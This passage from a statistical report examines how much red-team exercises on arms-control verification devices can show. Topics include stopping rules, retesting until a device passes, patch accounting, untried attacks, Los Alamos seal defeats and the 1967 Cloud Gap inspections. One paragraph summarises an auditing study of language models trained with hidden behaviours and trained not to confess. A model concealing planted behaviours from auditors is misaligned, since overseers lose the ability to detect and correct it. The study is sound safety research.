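| 100 | over 99.9% | 18% |

The worst prior assigns the 5% to enclosures that fall somewhat short of the standard and whose attempts are either all caught or all missed. Such an enclosure still explains 100 catches well, because it has an almost 90% chance of catching all 100. If attempts are independent, only nearly perfect enclosures remain plausible after 100 catches, and the uniform prior gave those very little probability.

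The fall to zero therefore depends on the prior for x. In their other 2022 paper, Salako and Zhao show that the fall does not happen if the assessor gives some probability to a perfect system. With a 20% chance that the enclosure never misses this kind of attempt and the same 5% doubt, the worst-case confidence would approach 82%. They also find that a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than no failures, because a failure between successes rules out the possibility that all attempts must have the same outcome.

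Red-team attempts do not fit the theorem's assumptions well. The chain directly links each test only to the previous one, so correlation fades with distance. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring tests falls to about 0.06 between the first and fifth. In a group that shares an enclosure and a specialist, the first and fifth attempts may be as closely related as the first and second. The chain also keeps the failure probability constant, but red teams learn as they go and developers repair what the team breaks. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that their model cannot represent changes to the software between tests. Their methods also require tests to be sampled at random, with each kind appearing as often as it would in real use, and nobody knows how often a hostile state would use each method.

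The percentages in the table are therefore only illustrative and should not be used to forecast the results of a real exercise. The case λ = 1 applies more directly to real exercises because it doesn't depend on the order of the attempts. According to Salako and Zhao, an unreliable program might pass every test because the tests are unrepresentatively easy or because the scoring procedure overlooks failures. Either could happen in a red-team exercise, for instance if the specialists know only crude methods, or if the inspectors report tampering because they know that the team has opened every enclosure. More catches under the same conditions would not expose either problem, so Salako and Zhao make the assessor responsible for investigating both and ruling them out.

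## Stopping, retesting and repair after a miss

Every bound so far assumes that the team fixed the number of attempts in advance. But red teams often stop once a specialist has opened an enclosure without leaving a trace, because they have their finding and little reason to pay for another attempt. Suppose the inspectors catch the first nine attempts and miss the tenth, and the exercise ends there. The bound on p depends on whether the team had planned ten attempts or had planned to stop at its first success.

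### Two bounds from one record

If the team had planned ten attempts, the exact bound for nine catches out of ten applies. It is the solution of

10 × p^9 × q + p^10 = 0.05

which is 61%, as before.

If the rule was to stop at the first miss, the miss could only come last. A better result would have been a longer run of catches before it, so doing at least this well means that the first nine attempts all end in catches, whatever happens next:

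p^9 = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/9) = 0.717

The same ten results now support a p of at least 72%, which is the zero-miss bound for nine attempts. The final miss does not lower the bound, because an exercise run under this rule continues until a miss occurs.

More generally, a team may stop at its r-th miss. The chance that this miss comes on attempt n is

P(r-th miss on attempt n) = C(n − 1, r − 1) × p^(n − r) × q^r

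which is the negative binomial distribution. The resulting bound always equals the exact bound with the last attempt dropped. For k catches and r misses, the spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.05, k, r), where a fixed number of attempts would require BETA.INV(0.05, k, r + 1). Four catches followed by a miss support 47% under this rule, compared with 34% if the team had planned five attempts.

If no stopping rule was written down, the lower figure is the safe one to report when the attackers decided when to stop, but not when someone who wants the device to pass made that decision. For example, a tester might work down the USACE table for 90% detection at 95% confidence, adding attempts after each miss until the sensor passes or the table runs out. A sensor with p = 0.9 would then pass about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

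### Whether the rule should matter

For a Bayesian with a fixed prior, the choice between these two stopping rules does not change the posterior. Let p be the probability of detection and q = 1 − p the probability of a miss. The probability of nine detections and one miss is 10 × p^9 × q if the team planned ten attempts and p^9 × q if it planned to stop at the first miss. The factor of 10 cancels when the posterior is normalized, so a uniform prior gives a Beta(10, 2) posterior for p in both cases.

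This is an instance of the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on p only through the likelihood. The Jeffreys prior violates this principle because it depends on the stopping rule. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the planned exercise can be expected to estimate p. *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation* (Sun and Berger, 2008) explains that this information grows with the expected number of attempts. A team that stops at its first miss makes 1/q attempts on average, so the prior gains a factor of 1/√q and changes from Beta(0.5, 0.5) to Beta(0.5, 0). *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), written for particle physicists, mentions the conflict with the likelihood principle as an "amusing sidebar".

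| 95% lower bound after nine catches and a miss | Ten attempts planned | Stop at first miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | 61% | 72% |
| Uniform prior | 64% | 64% |
| Jeffreys prior | 67% | 73% |

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether the stopping rule should affect the conclusions drawn from the data. In a discussion published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Leonard Savage recalled that when he first heard the case for ignoring the stopping rule, from George Barnard in 1952, he thought it a scandal that a professional could propose it. By the time of the discussion, he could hardly believe that anyone resisted the idea. Peter Armitage disagreed with him, saying that if an investigator deliberately stops once the results have strayed far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

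Savage replied that continued sampling is not certain to produce data that support a false conclusion. In the earlier example, an enclosure is either sound, with p = 0.95, or broken, with p = 0.30. Suppose a manufacturer with a broken enclosure keeps testing until the record favours "sound" by at least ten to one. By Savage's general result, the chance of ever reaching that ratio is at most one in ten, and here it is about 9%. He conceded that a determined experimenter is almost sure to mislead someone about a quantity that is only just on the wrong side of a threshold. A government misled in this way would believe that p is above 0.9 when it is slightly below, which would do little harm.

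The opposing view is that the stopping rule changes the experiment. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), an essay on a philosophy of statistics blog, argues that frequentists consider the stopping rule because it changes the test's error rates, not because they care about the experimenter's private intentions. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, restates the objection without frequentist assumptions. He argues that two experiments should not count as equally good evidence if they differ greatly in how often they would confirm a hypothesis when an alternative is true.

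Savage's guarantee also depends on the prior. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, De Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeated a simulation in which researchers stop when the odds reach ten to one or after 25 observations. The stated odds remained accurate, but the simulation drew the true values from the analyst's own prior. They conclude that only an analyst whose prior adequately represents real beliefs can fully handle this kind of stopping, and that most priors used in practice are chosen for convenience.

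The exact bound is attractive because it needs no prior, and two governments are unlikely to share one. But to use it, they have to agree on the stopping rule. They can do so without first settling the philosophical dispute between Bayesians and frequentists. *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference* defends the Bayesian position, yet accepts that an experiment's possible outcomes matter when choosing which experiment to run. The philosopher Andrew Backe similarly argues that some stopping rules are unacceptable to both schools at that stage.

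Even a committed Bayesian must account for the stopping rule when it is informative. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) calls a stopping rule informative if it depends on the unknown quantity other than through the data. Suppose a manufacturer's engineer knows that the hinge is weak and ends the exercise just before the team reaches it. The record is nine catches out of nine, but the decision to stop there is evidence of a weakness.

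### Retesting until the device passes

A manufacturer can also exploit repetition by running a complete test again whenever the device fails. A test of 22 straight detections supports a p of at least 90% with 90% confidence. A sensor with p = 0.85 should fail it, and usually does:

P(pass one test) = 0.85^22 = 2.8%

P(pass at least one of ten) = 1 − (1 − 0.028)^10 ≈ 25%

A sensor with p = 0.9 has a 10% chance of passing a single test and a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. Failed tests are also short, because they can end at the first miss. With p = 0.85, a test lasts between six and seven attempts on average.

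Someone who sees only the successful round cannot correct for this. Someone who knows how many rounds it took can, by a method Barnard suggested in the 1962 discussion. His example was a person determined to go on until a test of extrasensory perception gives an impressive result, and he proposed judging the evidence by how long that takes. For the sensor, the analyst looks for the p at which a pass within r rounds has a 10% probability:

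1 − (1 − p^22)^r = 0.10

A pass in the first round supports a lower bound of 90% on p, a pass in the third supports 86%, and a pass in the tenth supports 81%. If r, the round in which the sensor passed, is unknown, we can't report a bound, because any sensor with p above zero will eventually pass. The report therefore has to include every failed round, even those that the manufacturer calls rehearsals after seeing the result.

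Drug makers use the term "testing into compliance" for an abuse that BioPharm International describes as testing a batch repeatedly until one sample falls within specification, then accepting the batch on that result. It dates the wider problem to a 1993 court case between the US government and Barr Laboratories. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006), the US drug regulator wrote its guidance partly to stop laboratories from retesting without investigating the first failure.

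USACE's template for security sensors requires contractors to continue functional testing until every test has succeeded. This could cause the same problem if contractors were able to leave failures unreported, but a government representative witnesses the tests, and the final report must include all failures. The contractor must also explain the cause of each failure, the correction and the result of the retest. The government can require the contractor to repeat the entire test.

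Under the template, testers adjust a sensor's coverage or sensitivity if it cannot achieve the required run without a miss. The next round then tests a changed device, so the 25% figure applies only if the adjustment made no difference. If the adjustment helped, counting the earlier failures would understate the new p. The final round can still be misleading if the contractor tuned the device to the test.

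The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) made this criticism in 2007 of federal tests of new radiation detectors. Before the formal tests, officials had run nearly all the test materials through the detectors and let the manufacturers adjust their systems to identify them. GAO concluded that the tests were biased and had enhanced the detectors' performance. A later review team disagreed, according to American City & County's *Report Finds Inconclusive Answers To Radiation Detector Test*. In 2008, GAO objected that a test report had compared the detectors using results from a limited number of runs meant to show where the software needed improvement. One of those results was consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 85%, which is roughly the uncertainty left by four successes in eight runs.

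### Eight catches, a miss, a patch and six more catches

Adjustment matters even more in a red-team exercise, because much of its purpose is to find flaws so that somebody can fix them. Suppose a device catches eight attempts and misses the ninth. The developers patch it, and it catches six more. An analyst can treat this record in at least three ways. The last column of the table uses a uniform prior.

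| Treatment of the record | Counted as | p at least | Chance of catching the next five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the count after the patch | 6 of 6 | 61% | 58% |
| Keep everything | 14 of 15 | 72% | 57% |
| Delete the miss | 14 of 14 | 81% | 75% |

Restarting treats the patched device as new and ignores the first nine attempts. It remains valid even if the patch made the device worse, because all six remaining attempts tested the final version. But it discards the miss as well as the earlier catches. If the miss had come on the first attempt, keeping everything would give six catches out of seven and a bound of 48%, while restarting would still give 61%. If the miss had come on the fourth attempt, both methods would give 61%.

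Counting all attempts, including those made before the patch, assumes that the patch did not change the detection probability p. The 72% lower bound still holds if the patch raised p, because the earlier attempts tested a weaker version of the device and so make the final version look worse than it is. The bound can fail if the patch lowered p.

Developers will usually ask the team to delete the miss, on the grounds that the flaw no longer exists. Deleting it assumes that the patch would catch the ninth attempt, that it did not weaken anything else, and that the eight earlier catches still count. Even if all three hold, the method is badly biased, because a team that deletes every miss it has patched will always report a perfect record. Suppose a device has so many small flaws that patching a few leaves its detection probability p at about 0.7. If the team makes 15 attempts and deletes the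 misses, the lower bound it calculates will be above 0.7 in 87% of exercises, when it should be that high in at most 5%.

### Littlewood and Wright's rules for repaired software

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines this choice for a program designed to shut down a nuclear reactor. The program was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. With a uniform prior, 4,602 simulated demands without a failure make it 99% probable that the program meets this requirement. If the program failed during the test, the regulator would insist on a repair, and the proposal was then to repeat the same test from the beginning. This looked conservative because it ignored the successes before the failure.

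Littlewood and Wright showed that requiring 4,602 new successes after a repair is not always conservative. They kept the whole test record and assumed that the repair had not improved the program. Under their rule, one failure raises the total requirement to 6,635 demands, whenever it happens. A program that fails on its first demand needs 6,634 further successes, and one that fails on its 1,000th needs 5,635. Requiring only 4,602 is too lenient in both cases, and is stricter than their rule only if the failure comes after demand 2,033.

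They preferred a different rule, based on the chance of completing a stated number of future demands without a failure. A first failure roughly doubles the posterior mean of the failure probability, so restoring the forecast takes about twice as much testing. They chose a forecasting standard that also required 4,602 successes at the start, and one failure raised the total to 9,229. Under this rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the one before it, however late the failure came.

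The next table applies both rules to an enclosure, with a uniform prior. The totals include the misses, and the team must make all the attempts after the latest patch without another miss.

| Misses so far | Total attempts for a 95% chance that p is above 0.9 | Total attempts for an 85% chance of catching the next five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 | 45 | 59 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 | 75 | 122 |

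After a miss on the ninth attempt, the first rule requires 36 further catches and the second requires 50. The two rules also explain why the result of the earlier comparison depends on which question is asked. For the device that caught six attempts after its patch, restarting the count gives a much smaller lower bound on p than keeping all the results, but a slightly higher chance of catching the next five attempts.

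### Giving credit for the repair

A reliability-growth model is used to estimate how much repairs have helped. One basic model, which Goudie (2015) calls Jelinski-Moranda, assumes that a program starts with an unknown number of faults, each contributing equally to the failure rate. It also assumes that each failure reveals one fault, which the developers remove perfectly, so the rate falls by the same amount each time.

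A version for the enclosure would have N flaws, each letting through a share f of attempts. The miss probability is N × f before the patch and (N − 1) × f after it, so the probability of eight catches, a miss and six catches is

(1 − N × f)^8 × N × f × (1 − (N − 1) × f)^6

The best fit is N = 1 and f = 1/9, which means the enclosure had one flaw, the developers removed it, and p is now 100%. The evidence for this is very weak, because the record is only 1.7 times as likely under that explanation as under the best-fitting alternative with an enormous number of tiny flaws, in which the patch made practically no difference. A long series of failures at growing intervals could help distinguish the two explanations, but there is no trend to fit after only one miss.

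Littlewood and Wright gave no credit for repairs for a related reason. The limited evidence available suggested that individual software faults differ in their effects by several orders of magnitude, and that some hardly matter. Fixing a fault therefore doesn't establish that the program has become noticeably more reliable. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concluded that only claims of relatively modest reliability are scientifically justified.

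They acknowledge that their own rules are still too optimistic in one respect. Their model doesn't allow for a repair that introduces a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse such a fault could make the program. They left this problem unsolved.

Hardware patches can backfire in similar ways. A denser sensing mesh may need an extra cable, and an intruder can tamper through the hole made for it. New firmware may block a way to suppress an alarm but add an update channel that an operator can misuse. A more sensitive sensor may raise so many false alarms that inspectors begin to dismiss real ones.

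Repeating the first eight attempts on the patched device would show whether it still catches them. Six new catches also provide some reassurance. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the patch reduced p to 0.5 for the methods the team used, and that p is otherwise 0.95. Six catches lower that chance to about 0.2%. They would not change a 10% chance that the patch instead opened a gap that only a different method would find.

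## Attacks that were tried and attacks that were not

A device can catch every method the red team uses and still be unable to detect another. A high overall catch rate can also hide a weakness against one of the methods used, because it averages over the red team's mix of attacks. A state that intends to cheat picks its own mix and has no reason to use methods that usually fail.

### The average and the weakest class

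Suppose a red team groups its attacks into five classes by method of evasion and makes four attempts in each class, and the inspectors catch all twenty. If the attempts are independent, the zero-miss bound for twenty attempts applies to the average over the five classes, as it did for different ways of crossing a perimeter sensor. A state that picked a class at random would therefore get through at most 14% of the time.

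Now let w be the miss probability of the worst class. The inspectors can catch all twenty attempts only if they catch the four in that class, so

P(all twenty caught) ≤ (1 − w)^4

Setting the right side equal to 0.05 gives w = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. The two bounds are consistent. A device that never misses in four classes but misses 53% of attempts in the fifth has an average miss probability of 10.5%, and it would produce a perfect record in 5% of exercises. A state that discovered the weakness in the fifth class could use it to evade detection more than half the time.

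The 53% bound applies to all five classes at once, without the usual correction for making several claims from one experiment. That correction accounts for each extra claim being another chance to be wrong. It would divide the 5% among the five classes and raise the bound to 68%. It is unnecessary here because all four attacks in every class were caught. If any class had a miss probability above 53%, the chance of catching all four of its attacks would be less than 5%, and the chance of a perfect record across all five classes would be no higher. If two classes had miss probabilities just above 53%, the chance of a perfect record would be about 0.25%.

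The same reasoning applies to records with misses, as long as the analyst computes the exact bound for each class and reports the highest. One miss among the four attempts in a class raises its bound to 75%. The reasoning fails if the analyst reports only the best class. If all five classes had miss probabilities just above 53%, the inspectors would still catch all four attempts in at least one class in about 23% of exercises, and a vendor who quoted the 53% bound for that class would be wrong each time.

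The worst-class bound requires independence only within a class, so it still holds if an inspector's good day made results correlated across classes. But if the four attempts in a class were certain to have the same outcome, they would count as one attempt, and the bound would be 95%.

| Attempts per class, all caught | Total attempts | Average miss probability at most | Worst-class miss probability at most |
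|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 14% | 53% |
| 10 | 50 | 5.8% | 26% |
| 20 | 100 | 3.0% | 14% |
| 29 | 145 | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Bounding the miss probability of the worst class at 10% takes 29 attempts in each of the five classes, or 145 in all. Bounding the average at 10% takes only 29 attempts in total. The worst-class bound depends on the class with the fewest attempts. If the team had made 16 attempts in one class and one in each of the others, the bound on the average over that mix would still be 14%, but the miss probability of the worst class could be as high as 95%.

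The bound also depends on how the team groups attacks into classes. If one class contains two methods and the team tried each twice, the worse method could have a miss probability of up to 78%.

In a Bayesian analysis, the number of classes matters. If each class has an independent uniform prior, then after four catches in a class, the chance of missing the next attempt in that class is 1/6, or 17%. A state that knew which class was weakest would have a 35% chance of success, the posterior mean of the highest of the five miss probabilities. With ten classes and four catches in each, that mean would be 43%, although the exact bound would still be 53%. An analyst who pooled the twenty catches under a single uniform prior would put the chance of a miss at 1/22, or 4.5%.

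### The attack nobody thought of

Adding classes does not help with a method that nobody on the red team has imagined. Let h be the probability, before anyone searches, that a working but unknown attack exists, and let s be the probability that the search would find it if it exists. There are three possibilities: the attack exists and the team finds it (h × s), it exists and the team overlooks it (h × (1 − s)), or it does not exist (1 − h). An empty search rules out the first, which leaves

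P(attack exists, given an empty search) = h(1 − s)/(1 − hs)

If h and s are both 50%, an empty search lowers the probability that an attack exists to 0.25/0.75, or 33%. This is the same kind of update as for the enclosure that was either sound or broken. An empty search multiplies the odds that an attack exists by 1 − s.

| h before the search | s = 25% | s = 50% | s = 80% | s = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
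| 20% | 16% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 43% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 87% | 82% | 64% | 31% |

Repeating known attacks does not change h, because a device with a hidden weakness catches them just as often as a device without one. Even if the device caught all 145 attempts, h would stay at 50%.

The possibility of an unknown attack sets a minimum level of risk. Suppose there is still a 33% chance that such an attack exists, a cheating state has a 50% chance of discovering it, and the attack then works 90% of the time. The state has about a 15% chance of success through that attack alone, even if the device catches every known attack.

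A second empty search lowers h by less than the formula might imply. Suppose half of unknown attacks are easy and half are hard, and a search finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The average s is 50%, so the first empty search lowers h from 50% to 33%. But an attack that the first search missed has a 90% chance of being hard, so a second search of the same kind would find it only 18% of the time. A second empty search therefore lowers h to 29%, whereas it would have lowered h to 20% if s were still 50%. Because an attack that the red team missed is more likely to be hard, the state's own search is also less likely to find it than it first appeared.

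People searching for sunken wrecks use the same formula, with h as the chance that the wreck lies in a given area. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone et al., 2014) describes the hunt for an airliner that disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009. Search crews listened for the flight recorders' acoustic beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. Several more searches failed before a team found the wreck in April 2011. According to *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the acoustic search appears to have covered the crash site, but the beacons had failed.

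Anyone who assumed the beacons were working would have treated the silence as stronger evidence than it was. Suppose, for illustration, that listening ships would pick up a working beacon 90% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that no beacon works. The chance of detection, s, is then 63%. If an area has a 50% chance of containing the target, an empty search lowers that chance to 27%, whereas assuming an s of 90% would lower it to 9%. Similarly, a red team that lacks a necessary instrument or skill cannot make up for it by searching longer.

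### Planting flaws to measure the search

One way to estimate s is to hide known flaws in the test units, without telling the red team, and count how many it finds. This gives an ordinary catch record, with the red team as the detector. If the team finds six of eight planted flaws, the observed rate is 75%, the exact lower bound on s is 40%, and the mean under a uniform prior is 70%. The formula for a single search uses only the mean, so a search that found no real flaws would lower h from 50% to 23%. If s were at its lower bound, h would fall only to 38%.

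This works if planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, but there is good evidence from software that they can be much easier to find. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to other software to try to crash it, for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. In one target, the network tool tcpdump, the fuzzers found 59 of 76 planted bugs and none of the 28 known real ones. Across all the targets, they found none of the 50 real bugs available.

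An analyst who took the tcpdump rate of 78% as s would lower h from 50% to 18% after an empty search. If the 28 real bugs are a fair sample, s is at most about 10%, and h would still be at least 47% after the same search. Bundt and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the planting software, which tends to put bugs along the path a program follows for ordinary inputs, while real bugs lie farther away. Newer planting methods made the bugs harder to find, but they were still significantly easier to find than real ones. Testing an enclosure with planted flaws would probably have the same problem, because organisers can plant only flaws that somebody has already thought of, and the enclosure's designers will have looked for those.

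The chance of detecting a flaw depends on how it was planted as well as on what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent try to identify it. They trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained all the models not to confess. With the best of 13 sets of tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 58% of runs overall. Its rate was between 83% and 87% for the models trained on documents, which implies about 31% for those trained on conversations. An organiser who had used only documents would have concluded that a search that finds nothing lowers h from 50% to about 13%, but for the models trained on conversations it would lower h only to about 41%.

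The experiment also gives a reason to use a different method for a second search. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it summaries of conversations from another auditing program, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. The average over all the behaviours was slightly lower with the summaries, but each search was better at finding one of these two behaviours.

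Comparing two red teams' findings is another way to estimate s. Suppose one team finds six real flaws, the other finds five, and three are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's six flaws, which suggests an s of about 50%. If the teams work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 6 × 5/3 = 10. The teams have found eight between them, so about two remain. But some real flaws are easier to find than others, and the ones on both lists are likely to be the obvious ones, so this estimate of s is probably too high. The method also gives no estimate when neither team finds anything.

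### Estimating unseen types with Good-Turing

The Good-Turing estimate asks how likely the next observation is to be of a type nobody has seen before. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, I. J. Good credited it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. If f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in n observations, then

P(next observation is a new type) ≈ f₁/n

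To see why, imagine that each of the n observations in turn had been the last to arrive. It would have been of a new type only if no other observation shared its type, which is true of f₁ of them. Suppose outside researchers submit 20 working attacks on a prototype, and the organisers sort them into eight types, three of which appear only once. The chance that the next working attack will be of a new type is then about 3/20, or 15%.

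The method can be used even when no attack has worked. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats each distinct behaviour of a program as a type. An error that has not yet occurred would be a new type, so the chance that the next test exposes an error is no higher than the chance that it produces any new behaviour. A red team could sort its failed attempts by the combination of sensors that caught them. If four of twenty attempts each set off a combination that no other attempt did, the estimated chance that the next attempt produces a new outcome is 20%, which includes the chance of a miss by a new route.

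All of this assumes that the observations, including the next one, are random draws from one fixed source. A planned exercise breaks that assumption badly. In the earlier example, the team made four attempts in each of five classes, so no class appeared exactly once and the estimated chance of a new class is zero. That zero is entirely a result of the plan, and it would be the same even if there were a hundred classes the team hadn't tried.

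The bound in *STADS* covers only errors within the testing program's own search space, and an adversary such as a hostile laboratory may search outside it. The estimate also measures how often new types of attack turn up, not whether any exist. An attack that one attempt in a thousand would find adds almost nothing to the estimate, but a state with years to prepare could make those thousand attempts. A low estimate from a fuzzer at least rests on millions of inputs, which is far more searching than a red team does in twenty attempts.

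### The Los Alamos seal assessments

The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has produced the closest thing to a long record of searches for attacks on tamper-evident hardware. The team studied seals, which are supposed to show an inspector that somebody has been in, not to keep people out. An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 designs, some in use or under consideration for arms control, and the researchers defeated every one. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, extended the work to 198 designs and demonstrated 289 attacks, including at least one successful attack on each design. Expensive high-tech seals did little better than many cheap ones.

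*Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives updated totals of 244 designs and 393 attacks. About 19% of the designs played some part in nuclear safeguards. The median time to devise a successful attack was 12 minutes, and the mean was 2.3 hours. For seals like these, even a short search has a high s.

If the 198 designs were a random sample, the defeat of all of them would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 98.5% of such designs have a workable attack. They were not, but it would be hard to argue that h is far below 1 for an ordinary seal. Chips may be little more secure. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, three attackers tried to add malicious circuits to chip layouts that four teams, totalling 23 designers, had hardened against such attacks. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable vulnerabilities.

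When h is close to 1, an empty search is weak evidence about the device. If h is 99% and s is 50%, it lowers h only to 98%. Johnston and Garcia similarly write in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that an assessment which finds no problems has "zero value". They hold that every security device has several vulnerabilities, so an empty result reflects on the assessors. Johnston also said in a 2006 talk that most vulnerabilities will never be discovered by either side. If that is right, a state's chance of finding a working attack matters more than whether one exists.

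The 289 defeats can't be used to calculate a miss rate because they include only attacks that the team developed until they worked, and there is no matching count of attacks that failed. Even a demonstrated defeat isn't always certain to go unnoticed. Johnston and Garcia point out that inspectors will sometimes overlook a crude attack and sometimes notice a subtle one. Measuring how often would require showing inspectors a mix of attacked and untouched seals without telling them which are which. Sponsors were rarely willing to pay for such blind tests and usually settled for a description or a demonstration. When inspectors did take part, they were on high alert, and managers tended to send their best ones.

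Clients frequently gave the team only one sample and wanted it back undamaged, although Johnston and Garcia say the most effective assessments need dozens or even hundreds. The team ran out of time and money before it could study the hundreds of possible attacks, and it had no obvious rule for choosing among them. The search also had no clear end point, because nobody can tell when they have found the best attack. In this report's terms, the team couldn't estimate s. Johnston and Garcia concluded that the problems of designing such experiments, analysing the results and presenting them in a statistically meaningful way were "largely unresolved".

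### What a stated set of attacks can still support

That conclusion is right about the device as a whole, but some numbers from an exercise are still useful. If a team states its attack classes in advance, fixes the number of attempts and has inspectors work blind, four catches out of four in each of five classes bound the miss probability for the worst of those classes at 53%. This holds even if there are a hundred other attacks that nobody tried. Such an exercise is enough to reject a device that fails against well-known methods, or to check whether a patch has closed the gap it was meant to close.

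The Los Alamos team attached a condition of this kind to its own results. It graded each defeat by how thorough an inspection it would survive, from the usual routine up to state-of-the-art forensic analysis. About 15% of the 289 defeats received the top grade because the team could not identify any technology that would reveal them. A government that reads "defeated under routine inspection" can respond by paying for better inspections.

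Veterinary authorities face the same difficulty when they must show that a country is free of a disease. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, studied a fox tapeworm that nobody had found in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. No survey can rule out a single infected fox. They therefore assumed that the parasite, if present, would infect at least a stated share of each species, called the design prevalence (1% for foxes), and calculated how likely the surveys were to miss it. Starting from even odds, they put the probability that each country was free of the parasite at 98% or 99%.

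The result depends heavily on the assumed share of infected foxes. By their formula, a test that detects 84% of infected foxes has a 92% chance of finding at least one case among 300 foxes if 1% are infected, but only a 22% chance if 0.1% are. Wahlström and colleagues reported that their results were sensitive to this choice, and the authorities can argue about it because it is written down. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes their general method as the current reference for such problems. A list of attack classes serves the same purpose for a red team as the assumed share does for a fox survey, because it shows what kind of weakness the exercise had a real chance of finding.

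The comparison understates the red team's problem in one way. A state would switch to an attack that the team left out, whereas a tapeworm does not choose its host species according to the vets' survey plan. A manufacturer may also design a device to catch the listed attacks and little else. Johnston and Garcia describe a similar problem among security managers who focus so hard on satisfying auditors that they lose sight of real threats. In a 2006 talk, Johnston goes further and rejects using vulnerability assessments to pass a test or generate metrics. That objection is sound for the open-ended search, in which the team should follow its ideas wherever they lead. The counted trials can be run separately afterward, using some of the attacks that the search found.

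The tapeworm model also lowers the probability of freedom each year to account for the chance that an infected animal has brought the parasite in since the last survey. New negative results raise it again. New tools can similarly make an attack feasible after a search has ended. If a search that finds nothing leaves a 33% chance that an unknown attack exists, and there is a 10% chance each year that a new one becomes possible, the chance that one exists rises to 40% after a year without further searching.

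## What past exercises with staged evasion found

The Los Alamos team could show that a seal could be defeated, but not how often inspectors would miss the attack. Other exercises counted catches and misses, and some of those counts are public. The most detailed public counts come from a 1967 test in which US inspectors tried to judge whether their hosts were really destroying nuclear weapons.

### Field Test FT-34

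In the 1960s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union each dismantle some of their nuclear weapons and hand over the uranium and plutonium for peaceful use. Each side would want to watch the other's work, and neither wanted to reveal how its weapons were built. Project Cloud Gap staged a rehearsal at four American weapons plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* describes the project as a joint effort by the Defense Department and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a secret report that the government later declassified, gives the results.

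The organisers divided 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes into four identical batches, each with ten real weapons and eight fakes. The 26 inspectors were military men with some experience of nuclear weapons or chemistry, and they had ten days of training. They worked in two groups, each containing two-man and four-man teams, and each group inspected two of the batches.

The hosts cheated by presenting fakes for destruction and later by tampering with the laboratory tests that inspectors relied on to check the recovered uranium and plutonium.

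The organisers also varied how closely the inspectors could examine each object. At the lowest of four levels, the teams could weigh the object and measure its outside, but tape covered the markings and access doors. Each higher level gave them more access than the one below it.

| Access level | What it added | Fakes called fake | Real weapons called real | All calls correct | Secret items exposed over the whole test |
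|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighing and measuring the exterior | 3% | 85% | 48% | 34 |
| 2 | Open access doors, Geiger counters | 40% | 90% | 68% | 41 |
| 3 | Photographs, instruments that identify radioactive materials | 53% | 92% | 75% | 60 |
| 4 | X-ray plates | 62% | 95% | 80% | 112 |

On average across the four levels, the inspectors recognised 40% of the fakes and correctly identified 91% of the real weapons. They made 720 calls, of which 478 (66%) were correct.

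### What the weapon calls measured

Ten of every 18 objects were real, so calling every object real would have scored 56%. The inspectors' score of 66% was only about 10 percentage points above that baseline, and at the lowest access level they scored 48%, which was below it.

Their alarms at that level were also unreliable. In a batch of eight fakes and ten real weapons, a team would on average have called 0.24 of the fakes and 1.5 of the real weapons fake, so about six in seven alarms would have been false. At the highest level, about nine in ten alarms would have been correct. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributed the false alarms to guessing by some inspectors, who had been told to call an object real unless they had evidence against it.

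The 40% catch rate depends heavily on which fakes the organisers chose to build. They used four designs, and expected inspectors to recognise one from the second access level onwards, another from the third and another at the fourth. The last was meant to pass at every level. If everything had gone to plan, inspectors would have recognised 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the fakes at the four levels, an average of 37.5%, which is close to the actual 40%. A real cheat would have had no reason to build the three easier designs, so the average is little help in estimating how often a serious fake would get through.

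If the 720 calls were independent trials, the two-sided 95% interval for the rate of correct calls would be 63% to 70%. But the teams made those calls on only 72 objects of nine designs, so an interval for how often inspectors would be right about a tenth design should be much wider.

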